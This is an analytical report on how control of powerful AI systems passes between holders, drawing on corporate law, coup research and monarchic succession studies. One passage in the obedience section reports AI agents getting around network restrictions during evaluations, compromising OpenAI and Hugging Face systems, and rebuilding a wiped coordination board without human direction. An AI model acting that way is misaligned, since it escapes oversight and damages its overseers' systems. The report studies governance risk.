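# Transferring Control over Powerful AI Systems without Succession Crises

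## What changes hands when control of an AI system is transferred

A frontier AI system is one of the most capable AI models of its time, together with the computers and software that run it. Control of such a system means the ability to decide what its developers train it to do, who may use it and when to stop it. A few companies hold that control today, and a few people in each exercise most of it. Those people will eventually retire, die, sell their shares or lose a vote, and someone else will take over. Succession is the transfer of control from one holder to the next, whether planned or not.

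Suppose that the chief executive of a leading AI company dies overnight. By morning, the engineers who run the company's largest model have three messages. The chair of the board writes that the directors have appointed an interim chief executive and that the current training run must stop. The deputy chief executive writes that the dead executive chose her as successor months ago and that the run must continue. A government official writes that the model is a matter of national security and that nobody may alter, copy or move it until officials arrive. Meanwhile, thousands of copies of the model are still carrying out instructions from the day before.

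Until the evening before, one person held four things that are now separated. Legal authority is the right to give orders about the system. Custody is practical possession of the model, the cryptographic keys that unlock it and the computers it runs on. Obedience is what the system actually does when it receives an instruction. Recognition is the willingness of staff, suppliers and the public to treat someone as the person in charge.

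*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines being in control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. It argues that the ability to set goals disappears when the holder ceases to exist, or when the members of a group cannot come together to choose. Both have happened in this case. The paper adds that control exists at different levels. Here, the engineers can keep the model running smoothly, but nobody can decide what it should be running for.

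### Legal authority

The board has the best formal claim. Stockholders own a company and elect its board of directors, and the board appoints the executives who run it day to day. Under the Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers* subchapter, part of the state law that governs Anthropic and many other American companies, the board manages the company's business or directs the people who do. When an executive dies, the company fills the post as its bylaws (its internal rules) provide, and if they contain no rule, the board chooses. The deputy therefore needs a bylaw or a board resolution to take the post, because a private promise from the dead executive doesn't appoint her.

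In practice the board's claim can be weak. If the chief executive held one of five board seats, four directors survive. They may meet by conference call, and could well have done so before eight o'clock. Three of them make a quorum, the minimum for a valid meeting, and a majority of those present decides, unless the company's documents require more. If only three join the call, two people could choose who commands the system, and both the director they outvoted and the one who missed the call would have an obvious reason to dispute the choice. If the directors act in writing instead, all of them must consent. Every director must also be a natural person, so a company cannot give the model a seat.

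Stockholders can usually remove Delaware directors by majority vote, with or without cause. When a founder dies, whoever votes the founder's shares next may therefore replace the directors who picked the successor. Elon Musk, for example, had 85.1% of the voting power in SpaceX ahead of its planned stock-market listing, according to Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026). SpaceX had by then merged with Musk's AI company, xAI. SpaceX's prospectus, the *S-1/A*, describes a share structure in which a single class of stock elects most of the board for as long as Musk holds the majority of that class.

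Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose founding certificate names some benefit to people other than its stockholders. The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter requires directors to balance that benefit, the stockholders' financial interests and the interests of anyone materially affected by the company's conduct. A new board inherits the stated purpose along with the authority, but the purpose is hard to enforce. Directors satisfy the duty if they are informed and disinterested and their decision is one that some person of sound judgment could approve. To sue over the balance, plaintiffs must own at least 2% of the shares or, at a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. Members of the public who fear what a successor will do with the model cannot sue on this basis.

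The official's letter might override all of this or have no legal force, depending on the statute behind it. The engineers can't judge which is the case.

### Custody

The engineers look after what is essentially a very large set of numbers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a model as a network of simple connected units, in which each number, or weight, sets the strength of one connection. Training adjusts the weights as the model makes mistakes. The first stage of training alone takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips, and developing a leading system from scratch cost hundreds of millions of dollars by the end of 2025. Deployment means putting the finished system to use, either inside the company or among customers. Training and deployment both need computing power, or compute, which includes the chips and the software and facilities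 that keep them working.

Model weights are expensive to train but easy to copy, so rival claimants can each hold the whole model, unlike a headquarters or most other things that heirs and boards have fought over. If a deputy copies the weights before the board dismisses her, she will still have them afterward. Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download, after which nobody can recall them. At that point, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) puts it, the developer's usage policy is "a document, not a control", because outsiders can remove the model's safeguards with an afternoon of retraining.

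A copy of the weights is still not a working system. According to *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), running a stolen model on the scale of today's leading services might cost a thief far more than the model cost to train. This would apply if developers stopped enlarging their training runs and instead used a hundred times more compute each time the model runs, so the size of the effect is uncertain, though the direction seems right. A claimant who held the weights but not the data centers could sell the model or use it on a small scale, but would have much less than the company had.

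The data centers may also belong to someone else. Anthropic pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for compute, as Axios reported from the listing documents, and SpaceX owns a competing AI developer. In a disputed succession, an owner like SpaceX would have to decide whose instructions to accept, and might have its own interest in the outcome. Business customers have less control, because they can change what they type into the model and the safeguards they build around it, but not the weights, the updates or the provider's logs. A ministry that relies on a model as a customer has no custody of it, whatever its legal powers.

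### Obedience

Because a model receives instructions as text, it may be unable to distinguish a message from the lawful board from one sent by an impostor with the same access. Its response depends on how its developers trained it and which channel the message came through. The person with legal authority over the system may therefore be unable to control it, because it follows someone else's orders.

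Microsoft AI's draft code of conduct and Anthropic's published rules both require that models never resist shutdown. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) calls this the right rule for the machine but objects that it leaves open who holds the switch and who decides to use it. The paper distinguishes technical control, whether anyone can monitor, constrain or stop a system, from institutional control, whether identifiable people have the information, authority, independence and time to decide that it should stop. On the morning after the death, technical control may be perfect, but three people have asked for three different things, and a rule of never resisting correction does not help in choosing among them.

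A lawful holder also cannot assume that an AI system will obey. Between May and July 2026, AI agents, which are models equipped to pursue tasks with little supervision, got around network restrictions during OpenAI's internal training and evaluations. They compromised parts of OpenAI's systems and of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. Rosenbacke and colleagues, citing the findings of a UN-mandated panel, report that no human directed the individual steps, and that when OpenAI wiped the message board the agents had been using, they built a new one within days of the evaluations restarting. OpenAI's legal authority was never in dispute and it owned the test environment, so obedience can fail even when title and ownership are intact. The episode is weaker evidence about successions, since no rival claimants were giving the agents orders.

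### Recognition

Legal title, keys and a compliant model are of limited use to someone whose engineers refuse to work and whose bank refuses to deal with them. Recognition can completely override legal authority, as it did in November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive and reinstated him within days. Recognition also tends to build on itself, because each engineer reading the three messages wants to know which one the other engineers will follow. Scholars of coups have studied this calculation at length among army officers.

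Outsiders have to make the same choice with less information. Rosenbacke and colleagues observe that different parties already hold the abilities to build, check and stop an AI system. Companies build the systems and make the decisions, independent evaluators can inspect and warn, and governments can regulate within their borders. When a company has two chief executives, an evaluator does not know which one to warn, and a supplier does not know whose signature authorizes the next block of computing time.

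It is unclear how much staff recognition will matter in future. A company whose engineers write the code and watch the servers cannot run without their cooperation, so they have something close to a veto over a claimant they reject. That veto presumably weakens as the AI system takes over more of their work. If it did all of the work, a claimant would need custody of an obedient system but hardly anyone's consent.

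### How a succession goes wrong

A succession crisis is a period in which rival claimants dispute who holds control, or in which nobody effectively holds it. The imagined company is in a succession crisis by morning. A transition window is the time during a succession when seizing control is easier than usual. The company's window may have opened much earlier, for instance when colleagues first learned that the chief executive was ill. It stays open after the board names a successor, until that person has the keys and knows whom to trust.

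Seizure means taking control without a right to it, by force, by deceit, or by exploiting custody one already has. It can happen without any visible crisis. If the deputy quietly changes the access codes and everybody goes on working for her, the board may not learn that it has lost control until it next tries to give an order.

Other failures take years. Drift is a gradual change in the purposes for which people use control as it passes from one holder to the next. For example, each successor may read the company's mission a little differently from the last, so that even if every handover is lawful, the fifth chief executive runs the system for ends that the first would have rejected. Lock-in is a state in which nobody can change the purposes or the rulers any longer. Preventing drift can cause lock-in, because a rule strict enough to stop every successor from altering the purpose would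 also stop a successor from correcting a mistake in it.

### Kinds of transfer

A transfer of control can be planned or sudden, accepted or contested by the people with a serious claim to control, and made between people in one institution or from one institution to another. These distinctions give eight combinations. Several have real cases, and the rest are hypothetical.

| Timing | Acceptance | Between | Example |
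|---|---|---|---|
| Planned | Consensual | Persons | Anthropic's rules for its board after its founders leave |
| Planned | Consensual | Institutions | xAI merges with SpaceX |
| Planned | Contested | Persons | Hypothetical: a president loses a scheduled election and will not give up the government's AI systems |
| Planned | Contested | Institutions | Lenders take most of the stock of MPower Financing, and other stockholders sue |
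| Sudden | Consensual | Persons | A director becomes interim chair of Meta's board when the chair dies |
| Sudden | Consensual | Institutions | Hypothetical: an insolvent AI company sells its models to a rival within a week |
| Sudden | Contested | Persons | OpenAI's board dismisses its chief executive in 2023 |
| Sudden | Contested | Institutions | Hypothetical: a government takes over an AI company by emergency order, and the company resists |

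Reuters reported in KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* in October 2026 that Anthropic's seven co-founders hold special voting stock, and that once most of them have left and that stock is gone, the board will divide into three groups of directors serving three-year terms. A single sentence in Meta's *Corporate Governance Guidelines* makes the lead independent director interim chair if the chair dies or is incapacitated, but it does not determine who votes the late chair's shares. Formal ownership can also change without changing who is in control. The xAI merger changed the owning institution, but Musk was in charge before and after.

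The contested transfer of control at MPower went about as well as one can. MPower, a student-loan company and public benefit corporation, ran short of cash in early 2025. A committee of independent directors approved financing from two existing lenders that would let them raise their joint holding from about 25% of the common stock to nearly 85%. Other stockholders sued, arguing that directors who hand over control must seek the highest price. The Delaware Court of Chancery dismissed the claims on July 29, 2026. Greco and Guarnera (2026), in *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties*, explain that the court held that directors of a public benefit corporation do not have that duty, because the statute requires them to balance other interests too. The plaintiffs had conceded that the committee was independent and disinterested.

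For AI companies organized in the same way, the ruling means that a board choosing between buyers may lawfully prefer the safer one to the richer one. It is less useful for predicting how a crisis would unfold, because the stockholders went to court and the judge ruled well over a year after the cash ran short. A claimant holding a copy of a frontier model's weights could do a great deal in that time.

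Nobody has yet observed a contested transfer of an AI system able to decide who rules a state. The 2023 dispute over control of OpenAI involved a company whose models had no such power. Evidence on how such a transfer might go therefore comes from states, companies and other dangerous technologies. States provide the most cases, with centuries of coups and disputed thrones. Company disputes have lower stakes but involve the legal forms that AI developers use. Other dangerous technologies, especially nuclear weapons, provide experience in separating physical possession from the right to give orders. These precedents are least like AI when it comes to obedience. A ruler's orders pass through many soldiers and officials, any of whom may refuse, whereas every copy of an AI system can run on the same set of weights.

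## Why a change of leader invites attempts to seize power

A coup is an illegal attempt by members of a state's elite to remove its leader. Army officers deciding whether to join one are in much the same position as the engineers with the three messages. Research on coups helps explain why a change of leader is dangerous even when everyone knows the rules.

### Coups as coordination problems

Naunihal Singh's *Seizing Power* studies 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000, about nine a year, and draws on 300 hours of interviews with participants. Singh thinks of a coup as a coordination game, rather than a battle that the stronger side wins or an election that the more popular side wins. He defines a coordination game as a situation in which "each individual has an incentive to do what others are doing" (quoted in Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first*). Officers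 who back the losing side may go to prison or die, so they try to work out which side most of the army will end up on.

Suppose an officer gains 10 by ending up on the winning side of a coup and loses 50 by ending up on the losing side. If the officer thinks the coup will succeed with probability b, joining is worth 10b − 50(1 − b) and staying loyal is worth 10(1 − b) − 50b. Joining is better whenever b is above one half. The officer's opinion of the president doesn't affect this choice, because one officer can't change who ends up ruling. An army in which everyone privately prefers the president could therefore overthrow him if each officer expected the others to join the coup.

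Singh found that plotters tended to succeed when they could make themselves look in control and certain to win. This would explain why plotters head for the radio station and why coups usually involve little bloodshed, since officers who think they know who will win are reluctant to lose soldiers fighting for the other side. The Soviet coup of August 1991 failed even though the top military command supported it.

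In The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power*, the political scientist Beth Rabinowitz objects that controlling the media is often not enough. Turkish plotters took over the state broadcaster, CNN Turk and a newspaper in 2016 and still failed. Singh's answer is that the message also has to be convincing, but the theory is hard to test if we can only tell that a message was convincing once the coup has worked. Rabinowitz's example from Ghana in 1967 is harder for the theory to explain. The plotters there controlled the messaging well enough to discourage senior officers from resisting, but loyal middle-ranking officers then arrested the plotters. Expectations matter a great deal, but some people will stay loyal even when they expect to lose.

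Officers ordinarily obey a leader because they expect other officers to obey, and this protects the incumbent even if they don't particularly like him or her. A vacancy removes the person everyone expected everyone else to follow. Officers may know which successor they prefer but not which one their colleagues prefer, so something as minor as which general reaches the television studio first can decide who takes power. In an AI company, the closest equivalent to the studio is probably the channel that staff treat as official, and anyone who can write to all of them from the chief executive's account has an early advantage. This assumes that a plotter needs many followers, which may become less true as AI systems take over followers' work.

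### How an expected death weakens loyalty

Supporters can start looking for another leader before the post is vacant. *Political Loyalty and Leader Health* (Bueno de Mesquita and Smith, 2018) starts from the idea that a leader's essential supporters stay loyal because they expect future rewards, and that a new leader might replace them. Let h be the chance that the present leader survives into the next period, and c the chance that a new leader would keep a given supporter. A supporter who defects keeps a place with probability c. A loyal one keeps it with probability h + (1 − h)c, because if the leader dies, the successor will choose supporters afresh. The advantage of loyalty is the difference, h(1 − c). If c is 0.2, the advantage is 0.8 when the leader is sure to survive and 0.4 when the leader has an even chance of dying.

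To test this, the two researchers added causes of death, mostly from obituaries, to Archigos, a data set on national leaders. Their main analysis covers 1,473 leaders and does not count deaths in office as removals. In the year they would die of a chronic illness such as cancer, leaders faced nearly four times the risk of domestic removal that healthy leaders faced. For other natural deaths, which supporters were less likely to see coming, the risk was about two and a half times that of healthy leaders.

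The evidence on coups specifically is weaker. A leader who would die of a chronic illness the following year faced about a 70% higher risk of irregular removal, such as by coup or revolution, but the estimate just misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. Nobody could measure what supporters knew at the time, either. Economic growth rose as chronically ill leaders approached death, as one would expect if they were spending more to keep their supporters. This counts against the rival explanation that sick leaders lose office because they govern badly.

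Leaders therefore have good reason to hide an illness. A chief executive who hides a diagnosis may keep the loyalty of senior staff, but the board has no time to prepare for succession.

### The crown-prince problem

The obvious precaution of naming a successor in advance creates a risk that the political scientist John Herz described in 1952 as the crown-prince problem. As Sharman (2023) summarizes the argument in *Coup Risk and Designated Successors in Autocracies*, the successor gains resources and allies from the position and has reasons to use them to take power early. The sooner the ruler goes, the longer the successor will rule, and the less time the ruler has to pick someone else.

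A named heir gives discontented people someone to gather around while the ruler is still alive. Elizabeth I of England understood this well, and told the Scottish ambassador that her people "have their eyes fixed upon the person who is next to succeed" (*The perennial problem of succession*, OUPblog, 2022).

Leaving the succession open is also dangerous. Sharman writes that the Ottoman Empire had no formal rule of succession for two centuries. The sultan sent his sons out to govern provinces, and when he died they raced to the capital. The son who won over the court and the army took the throne, and the others were murdered. Outsiders can also exploit such a fight. Broadstreet's *How Medieval and Early Modern Monarchies Cheated Death* notes that Pizarro took advantage of a fight between two brothers over the Inca throne when he invaded in 1531.

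The economist Gordon Tullock argued in 1987 that primogeniture, under which the eldest child (traditionally the eldest son) inherits, avoids the dilemma. The elite can organize around the heir, who is young enough to wait for the ruler to die naturally. A king's younger brother can't count on outliving him, so he has more reason to seize power early. *The prince—or better no prince?* (Konrad and Mui, 2017) models the choice of whether to name an heir as a game without a fixed end and separates two effects of naming one. The heir becomes a more dangerous rival (the elevated threat effect), but can also protect the ruler against other plotters, who now have two people to overthrow (the barrier effect). The ruler gains if the barrier effect is larger.

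Sharman argues that earlier theories overlooked the people who did not get the job. Once the ruler has named somebody else, a coup may be their only way to the top. Robert Mugabe fell from power in Zimbabwe after establishing his wife as his successor, which left the rival candidate with no peaceful route. Mexican presidents managed succession better, with 11 peaceful transfers of power between 1934 and 2000. Each president chose his successor from the cabinet but kept up the appearance that three or four ministers were still in the running. He told the party his choice as late as possible, so that the losers had little time to act.

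A ruler can't easily stay safe by choosing someone too weak to be a threat, because rulers need capable deputies to defend them against outsiders. *Last step to the throne*, an article on conflict between rulers and their successors, describes the resulting trade-off between loyalty and competence.

### Waiting or striking: an invented example

Some made-up numbers show how these considerations fit together. A plotter acts if

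pV − (1 − p)L > qδᵗV

On the left, p is the chance that an attempt succeeds, V is the value of holding power, and L is the loss if the attempt fails. On the right, q is the chance of getting power peacefully by waiting, t is the wait in years, and δ is the yearly discount factor, the fraction of its value that power keeps after each year of delay. Suppose V and L are both 100 and δ is 0.95.

| Potential plotter | q | t | Value of waiting | p | Value of striking | Better choice |
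|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A deputy with fair prospects | 0.3 | 5 | 23.2 | 0.55 | 10 | Wait |
| The same deputy after someone else becomes heir | 0.05 | 5 | 3.9 | 0.55 | 10 | Strike |
| The heir to a healthy ruler | 0.9 | 20 | 32.3 | 0.7 | 40 | Strike |
| The heir to an aging ruler | 0.9 | 5 | 69.6 | 0.7 | 40 | Wait |

The deputy becomes dangerous when someone else is nominated, even though a coup is no easier than before and the prize is no bigger. The barrier effect works in the other direction. If the new heir's presence cuts her chance of success from 0.55 to 0.5, a coup is worth nothing to her and she goes back to waiting. She breaks even at about 0.52, so small changes in that chance determine whether naming an heir starts a plot or prevents one.

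The heir to the healthy ruler would wait if her chance of success were 0.55, like the deputy's. She strikes because her position has brought her allies and access that raise it to 0.7. Distrust can also lead an heir to strike. An heir who expects to wait ten years values waiting at 53.9 if q is 0.9, but only 29.9 if she suspects that the ruler will replace her and q falls to 0.5. A ruler who changes heirs often to keep them weak gives each one a reason to act quickly.

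A lawful succession can also turn a patient rival into a plotter. The deputy in the first row was content to wait five years for an old ruler to go. If the ruler dies and a 40-year-old takes over, the deputy may have to wait 25 years, which reduces the value of waiting to 8.3, less than the 10 she gets by striking. These figures don't include the effect of any confusion over whom to obey, which might raise her chance of success for a few weeks.

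*Succession Rules and Leadership Rents* (Konrad and Skaperdas, 2005) argues that leaders reward supporters partly to keep them from seizing power. In the example, payments worth 8 today would be enough to keep the healthy ruler's heir loyal, provided that she would lose them by trying to seize power.

Disputes over AI companies would probably involve a smaller L, because an executive who loses a boardroom fight usually loses only a job. If L is 20, the deputy in the first row strikes whenever her chance of success is above 0.36, compared with 0.62 when L is 100. Raising V has a similar effect. Dividing both sides by V gives p − (1 − p)L/V > qδᵗ, so the loss matters less as the prize grows. With an enormous prize, the same deputy would strike at any chance above 0.23. If control of an AI system could one day decide who rules a state, punishments that deter ordinary plotters might not deter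 anyone.

Among other simplifications, the formula treats p as a number the plotter knows, but in a coordination game p depends on what everyone else expects.

### When attempts happen

Singh's data, reported by Good Authority, show that 80% of countries in sub-Saharan Africa, 67% in Latin America and 50% in Asia had at least one coup attempt between 1950 and 2000. About half of all coup attempts since 1946 failed, according to the Colpus data set, cited in *The Rush To Personalize* by Timoneda, Escribà-Folch and Chin. Nearly three-quarters of attempts took place in dictatorships, and serving members of the security forces took part in more than 96%.

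A failure rate of one half is high for something so dangerous. In the invented example, where the prize and the loss are equal, an attempt with even odds gains nothing on average. Many real plotters must have overestimated their chances or felt they had little to lose.

Elections can trigger coups. Wig and Rød (2016) report in *Cues to Coup Plotters* that a large proportion of coup attempts in autocracies follow elections. They argue that after a poor result or an angry reaction from the opposition, a ruler's allies learn that a revolution might succeed and that they might lose their positions. The allies may then remove the ruler first, either as a concession to the opposition or to repress it more harshly. Wig and Rød report that a statistical study of many cases supports this. They accept that elections can also stabilize a dictatorship, and *Elections in autocracies* describes the wider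 evidence as strikingly mixed, since a ruler can use elections to win over rivals and deter opponents. The danger seems to come from an unexpectedly weak result. A founder who barely survived a shareholder vote might face a similar risk.

A scheduled departure also tempts the departing leader to hold on to power. In an autocoup, an incumbent illegally extends their power or term of office. Zhu (2024), in *Power Acquisition and Leadership Survival*, counts 106 attempts between 1945 and 2020, of which 86 succeeded. That is a much higher success rate than that of ordinary coups, even though Zhu requires a successful autocoup to last six months and a widely used standard for coups is seven days. Presumably it helps that incumbents already command the people whose cooperation they need.

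### Which new leaders are vulnerable

Leaders who come to power irregularly often lose it irregularly too. Using Archigos data for 1945 to 2015, Zhu reports that 158 of 308 leaders who entered irregularly (51%) also left irregularly, compared with 213 of 1,472 leaders who entered by regular means (14.5%). About two-thirds of all irregular exits were coups.

Some of the gap between Zhu's two groups must come from differences between kinds of country, so the gap doesn't show that seizing power makes a leader easier to overthrow. The leaders who entered office regularly include those of democracies, where coups are very rare. In Bueno de Mesquita and Smith's data, irregular removals accounted for under 1% of departures in systems where leaders need the broadest support, and 46% where they need the narrowest.

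In *The Rise Predicts the Fall*, Sudduth and Bell (2018) limited their comparison to the 773 people who took over non-democratic governments between 1950 and 2016. They sorted these leaders by how they entered and left office, and estimated the yearly risk of each kind of exit, controlling for economic conditions, war and the type of regime. Leaders who had overthrown the whole previous regime, whether by rebellion, mass protest or a major coup, were less likely than ordinary successors to be removed by outsiders trying to overthrow the regime. This advantage faded after about nine years.

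One explanation is that a leader who has fought for power has shown everyone how strong his supporters are. An heir or a party nominee hasn't had that chance, and loyalty to the old leader doesn't automatically pass to the new one. Isabel Perón was the wife and vice president of Argentina's president, Juan Perón, and clearly his chosen successor, but she faced several coup attempts and lost power within two years of succeeding him.

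Sudduth and Bell found, however, that ordinary successors had no comparable disadvantage against assassins, foreign powers or reshuffling coups, in which one member of the ruling group replaces another and the regime survives. About 60% of leaders were still in power after three years, whether they had entered by force or by regular selection. A boardroom dispute at an AI company is more like a reshuffling coup than a revolution, so these results give little reason to think that a properly appointed chief executive is especially vulnerable to colleagues.

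A previous reshuffling coup seems to make another more likely. After the first two years or so, leaders who had come to power in a reshuffling coup were significantly more likely to lose it in another. A group that has replaced its leader by force may find it easier to imagine doing so again.

### After a failed coup

A failed attempt to seize power often strengthens the incumbent. Timoneda and colleagues studied this in dictatorships in 114 countries between 1946 and 2010. They measured personalism, the extent to which a dictator personally controls the regime, on a scale from 0 to 1 that combines eight indicators. Four concern the security forces, including whether officers are promoted for loyalty, and four concern the ruling party and high appointments.

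The personalism score rose by 0.06 on average when a dictator survived a coup attempt, compared with 0.009 in a year without an attempt. A statistical model of the surrounding months estimates that the score rose from 0.366 at the time of a failed coup to 0.497 two years later, an increase of more than a third. Most of the change was in the security forces.

Dictators who face coups may differ from those who don't, so the study compared 23 leaders who had survived a coup with leaders who had not yet faced one but later fell to a successful coup. The idea is that luck often decides whether a coup succeeds, so the two groups should have been similar beforehand. A year after the failed coup, the survivors' personalism was 0.06 higher than the comparison group's. Failed assassinations and the outbreak of civil wars had no such effect, which suggests that the threat has to come from inside the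 regime.

Fear of a coup normally stops a dictator from taking too much power. After a coup fails, the threat of another is less credible for a while, and the dictator has learned who is disloyal. Members of the elite who stayed out of the plot may accept a stronger ruler because they could lose their places if a rival faction won. In Sierra Leone, President Siaka Stevens survived a coup attempt on March 23, 1971. He signed a defense pact with Guinea three days later, and Guinean troops began arriving to protect him two days after that. By April 4 he had proposed a new paramilitary force to balance the army. His personalism score rose from 0.25 to 0.58.

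By analogy, an AI executive who survived an attempted ouster could remove the opponents who had revealed themselves and take personal control of access to the model weights. Many staff might go along with this, and a company that had divided authority among several people before the dispute could end up with one person in control.

The effect in dictatorships seems to weaken with time. When Timoneda and colleagues looked at leaders' entire time in office instead of the three years on either side of a failed coup, their estimates with full controls fell to between 0.04 and 0.06 and were at best marginally significant.

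## Whether succession rules prevent coups

The crown-prince problem gives a ruler a reason not to name an heir, while the barrier effect favors naming one. Political scientists can't tell from theory alone which usually matters more, so they have compared rulers with and without succession rules, mostly medieval kings and modern dictators. On the whole, those with rules did better, but researchers disagree about whether the rules were responsible.

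A succession rule might protect the incumbent by making other people less likely to try to remove him. It might produce an orderly handover, with no fight over the post. It might also help the regime survive, so that the same group stays in power after the leader has gone. People often treat evidence for one of these effects as evidence for the others, but one can occur without the others. When Zimbabwe's army turned on Mugabe in 2017, he lost office but his party kept power. At an AI company, protecting the chief executive from removal is good for the public only if the chief executive is worth keeping, whereas almost everyone gains from an orderly handover.

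### Kings and their heirs

Kokkonen and Sundell (2014), in *Delivering Stability*, tested Tullock's argument for primogeniture on 961 monarchs who ruled 42 European states between 1000 and 1800. They compared primogeniture with elective monarchy and agnatic seniority. In elective monarchies, members of the elite chose the king, usually from the royal family. Under agnatic seniority, common in early Poland and Kievan Rus, the throne went to the king's eldest brother before any of his sons.

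A monarch counted as deposed if domestic enemies murdered him or forced him to abdicate, or if he died in a civil war. Monarchs who died naturally, gave up the throne voluntarily or died fighting foreigners did not count.

| | Primogeniture | Election | Agnatic seniority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of monarchs | 451 | 386 | 124 |
| Share deposed | 16% | 49% | 57% |
| Average reign | 21.6 years | 12.4 years | 9.1 years |
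| Average age gap between monarch and successor | 22.3 years | 15.3 years | 9.6 years |

Kings may have become safer over these eight centuries for reasons unrelated to succession. Kokkonen and Sundell therefore controlled for the trend over time when they estimated each monarch's hazard, the risk that a monarch still on the throne loses it at a given moment. The hazard under primogeniture was 75% lower than in elective monarchies. With further controls for parliaments, religion, foreign threats and the age of the state, it was 63% lower.

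Agnatic seniority identifies the next king as clearly as primogeniture does, but the heir is nearly as old as the ruler. Kings under agnatic seniority were no safer than elected kings, and in some comparisons they were in much more danger. Kokkonen and Sundell conclude that a ruler is better off with no clear successor than with one of about the same age.

Kokkonen and Sundell also found that monarchs whose brothers succeeded them were four to six times as likely to have lost the throne as monarchs whose sons did. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because someone who overthrows a king will seldom hand the crown to the king's son. The overthrow may therefore explain who came next, rather than the expected successor explaining the overthrow. They acknowledge this problem.

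Another weakness is how the study selected succession laws. It included a law only if at least one succession followed it and the new ruler then lasted a year. This filter excludes laws that existed only on paper, but it also excludes laws that failed the first time they were used. States mostly moved toward primogeniture over the period, so the filter could exaggerate primogeniture's advantage. It seems unlikely to explain the whole gap between 16% and 49%, because it applies only to the first successor's first year.

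The pattern continues in the few remaining absolute monarchies, though there is very little data. Kokkonen and Sundell looked at 44 monarchs in nine countries who came to the throne after 1900. None of those in Bahrain, Brunei and Morocco, which practice primogeniture, were deposed. At least one monarch was deposed in each of the other six countries.

### Dictators and coup attempts

*Countering Coups* (Frantz and Stein, 2017) finds that dictators with formal succession rules face fewer coup attempts. Frantz and Stein argue that a succession rule gives some members of the elite more to gain by waiting than by plotting. In the earlier inequality for a plotter's choice, the rule raises q, the chance of getting power peacefully by waiting. Plotters then have trouble recruiting these people, which makes any coup harder to organize.

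Dictators who are already safe might be the ones who adopt succession rules. Frantz and Stein tried to deal with this by using instrumental variables. This method requires something that influences whether a country has a succession rule but has no other connection with coups. The researcher then uses only the differences in rules that come from that source, since the danger of a coup can't have produced them. Nobody can fully verify that there is no other connection. A dictatorship's constitution is connected to almost everything else in its politics, so a doubtful reader can usually think of one.

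This study measures coup attempts against sitting dictators. A succession rule could reduce those attempts without preventing disorder when the dictator dies.

### Orderly handovers

In *Winning the Game of Thrones*, Meng (2021) treats a peaceful transition as two problems: the incumbent has to survive the threat of a coup and then leave peacefully, and the successor has to be able to take over. Using original data on constitutional rules in African autocracies, Meng found that regimes whose constitutions name the vice president as successor were more likely to have peaceful transitions.

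She argues that other factions hesitate to challenge the handover because a vice president already has access to state resources. She considers naming a successor who has no power base ineffective. This complicates solving the crown-prince problem by choosing a weak heir, because a weakness that reassures the incumbent also encourages rivals to push the heir aside later.

Meng's earlier paper, *Autocratic Constitutions and Leadership Succession in Dictatorial Regimes*, examined autocratic successions worldwide from 1946 to 2015. Hereditary succession was extremely rare, and having a ruling party did not strongly predict a peaceful succession. The finding on vice presidents comes from only one continent. A peaceful transition also combines the old leader's safety with acceptance of the new leader, so a rule that achieved only one of these could still appear to achieve both.

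A better test of the handover itself would start when the ruler dies. Kokkonen and Sundell came close to this in *Leader Succession and Civil War* (2020), whose findings Opalo reproduces in *Leadership Succession and the Risk of Civil War in Autocratic Europe*. They combined new data on civil wars with the fates of monarchs in 28 European states over 800 years, and concentrated on monarchs who died naturally. When rebels overthrow a king, a civil war may follow because the country was already breaking up. Unrest among the nobles doesn't cause a king's natural death, so a war that follows one is more likely to be a result of the succession.

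Monarchs' natural deaths substantially raised the risk of civil war. The risk was smaller under primogeniture, and wars of succession declined drastically as hereditary monarchies replaced elective ones. Kokkonen and Sundell's 2022 book with Møller, which Broadstreet summarizes, also links primogeniture to fewer civil wars at succession in a sample of 27 monarchies.

Assassinations of leaders offer a similar test in modern states, since the regime rarely chooses when they happen. Sharman reports that Iqbal and Zorn (2008) found less political instability after assassinations in countries with formal or informal succession rules.

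### When dictators die in office

Medieval evidence suggests that a ruler's death is dangerous, but modern dictatorships usually get through one without much trouble. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz (2016), in *When Dictators Die*, argue that most changes of leader create an opening for a change of regime and that a death in office doesn't. They examined all 79 autocratic leaders who died of natural causes in office between 1946 and 2012, and compared them with leaders who left in other ways, such as coups, revolts and term limits. Their own summary, Good Authority's *What happens when ailing dictators die?*, gives these figures:

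| | Leader died in office | Leader left another way |
|---|---|---|
| Regime intact the following year | 87% | 43% |
| Regime intact five years later | 76% | 32% |
| Coup in the year the leader left | 6% | 32% |

The right-hand column is a poor comparison because it includes leaders who left because of a coup or a revolt, so a high rate of coups and collapsed regimes is partly built in. It is more useful to compare the 6% with Sharman's sample of autocracies, where successful coups took place in about 4% of all years. A dictator's death therefore doesn't seem to raise the risk much. However, the definitions and periods differ, and 6% of 79 deaths is only about five cases.

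Selection bias is a bigger problem, because a dictator who dies in office has avoided removal until then. Those in this group had been in power for 16 years on average, compared with seven for other leaders. A researcher told Meduza in *A very grim portrait* (2023) that personalist rulers are often vulnerable early on, before they have purged their rivals, but that death becomes the most likely way to leave office for those who have lasted 20 years. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith's work on illness points to the same gap in the data. If a dying ruler's supporters desert him and a coup removes him a month before he would have died, he isn't counted among the 79.

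Kendall-Taylor and Frantz attribute the calm to the interests of the people left behind. These people backed the old leader to the end, have good positions, and could lose everything in a fight, so they tend to unite behind someone new. Uzbekistan's president, Islam Karimov, died in September 2016 after ruling since independence in 1991. The constitution gave power to the chairman of the Senate, but the elite ignored this rule. Power went to the prime minister, Shavkat Mirziyoyev, without any visible struggle, and the regime survived.

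Institutions still made a difference. When the leader died, 22% of highly personalized dictatorships collapsed, compared with 6% of those with a strong party or another established way of choosing a successor. Only about ten regimes in the sample fell within a year, so this comparison depends on a few cases. When a regime fell, another autocracy replaced it 70% of the time.

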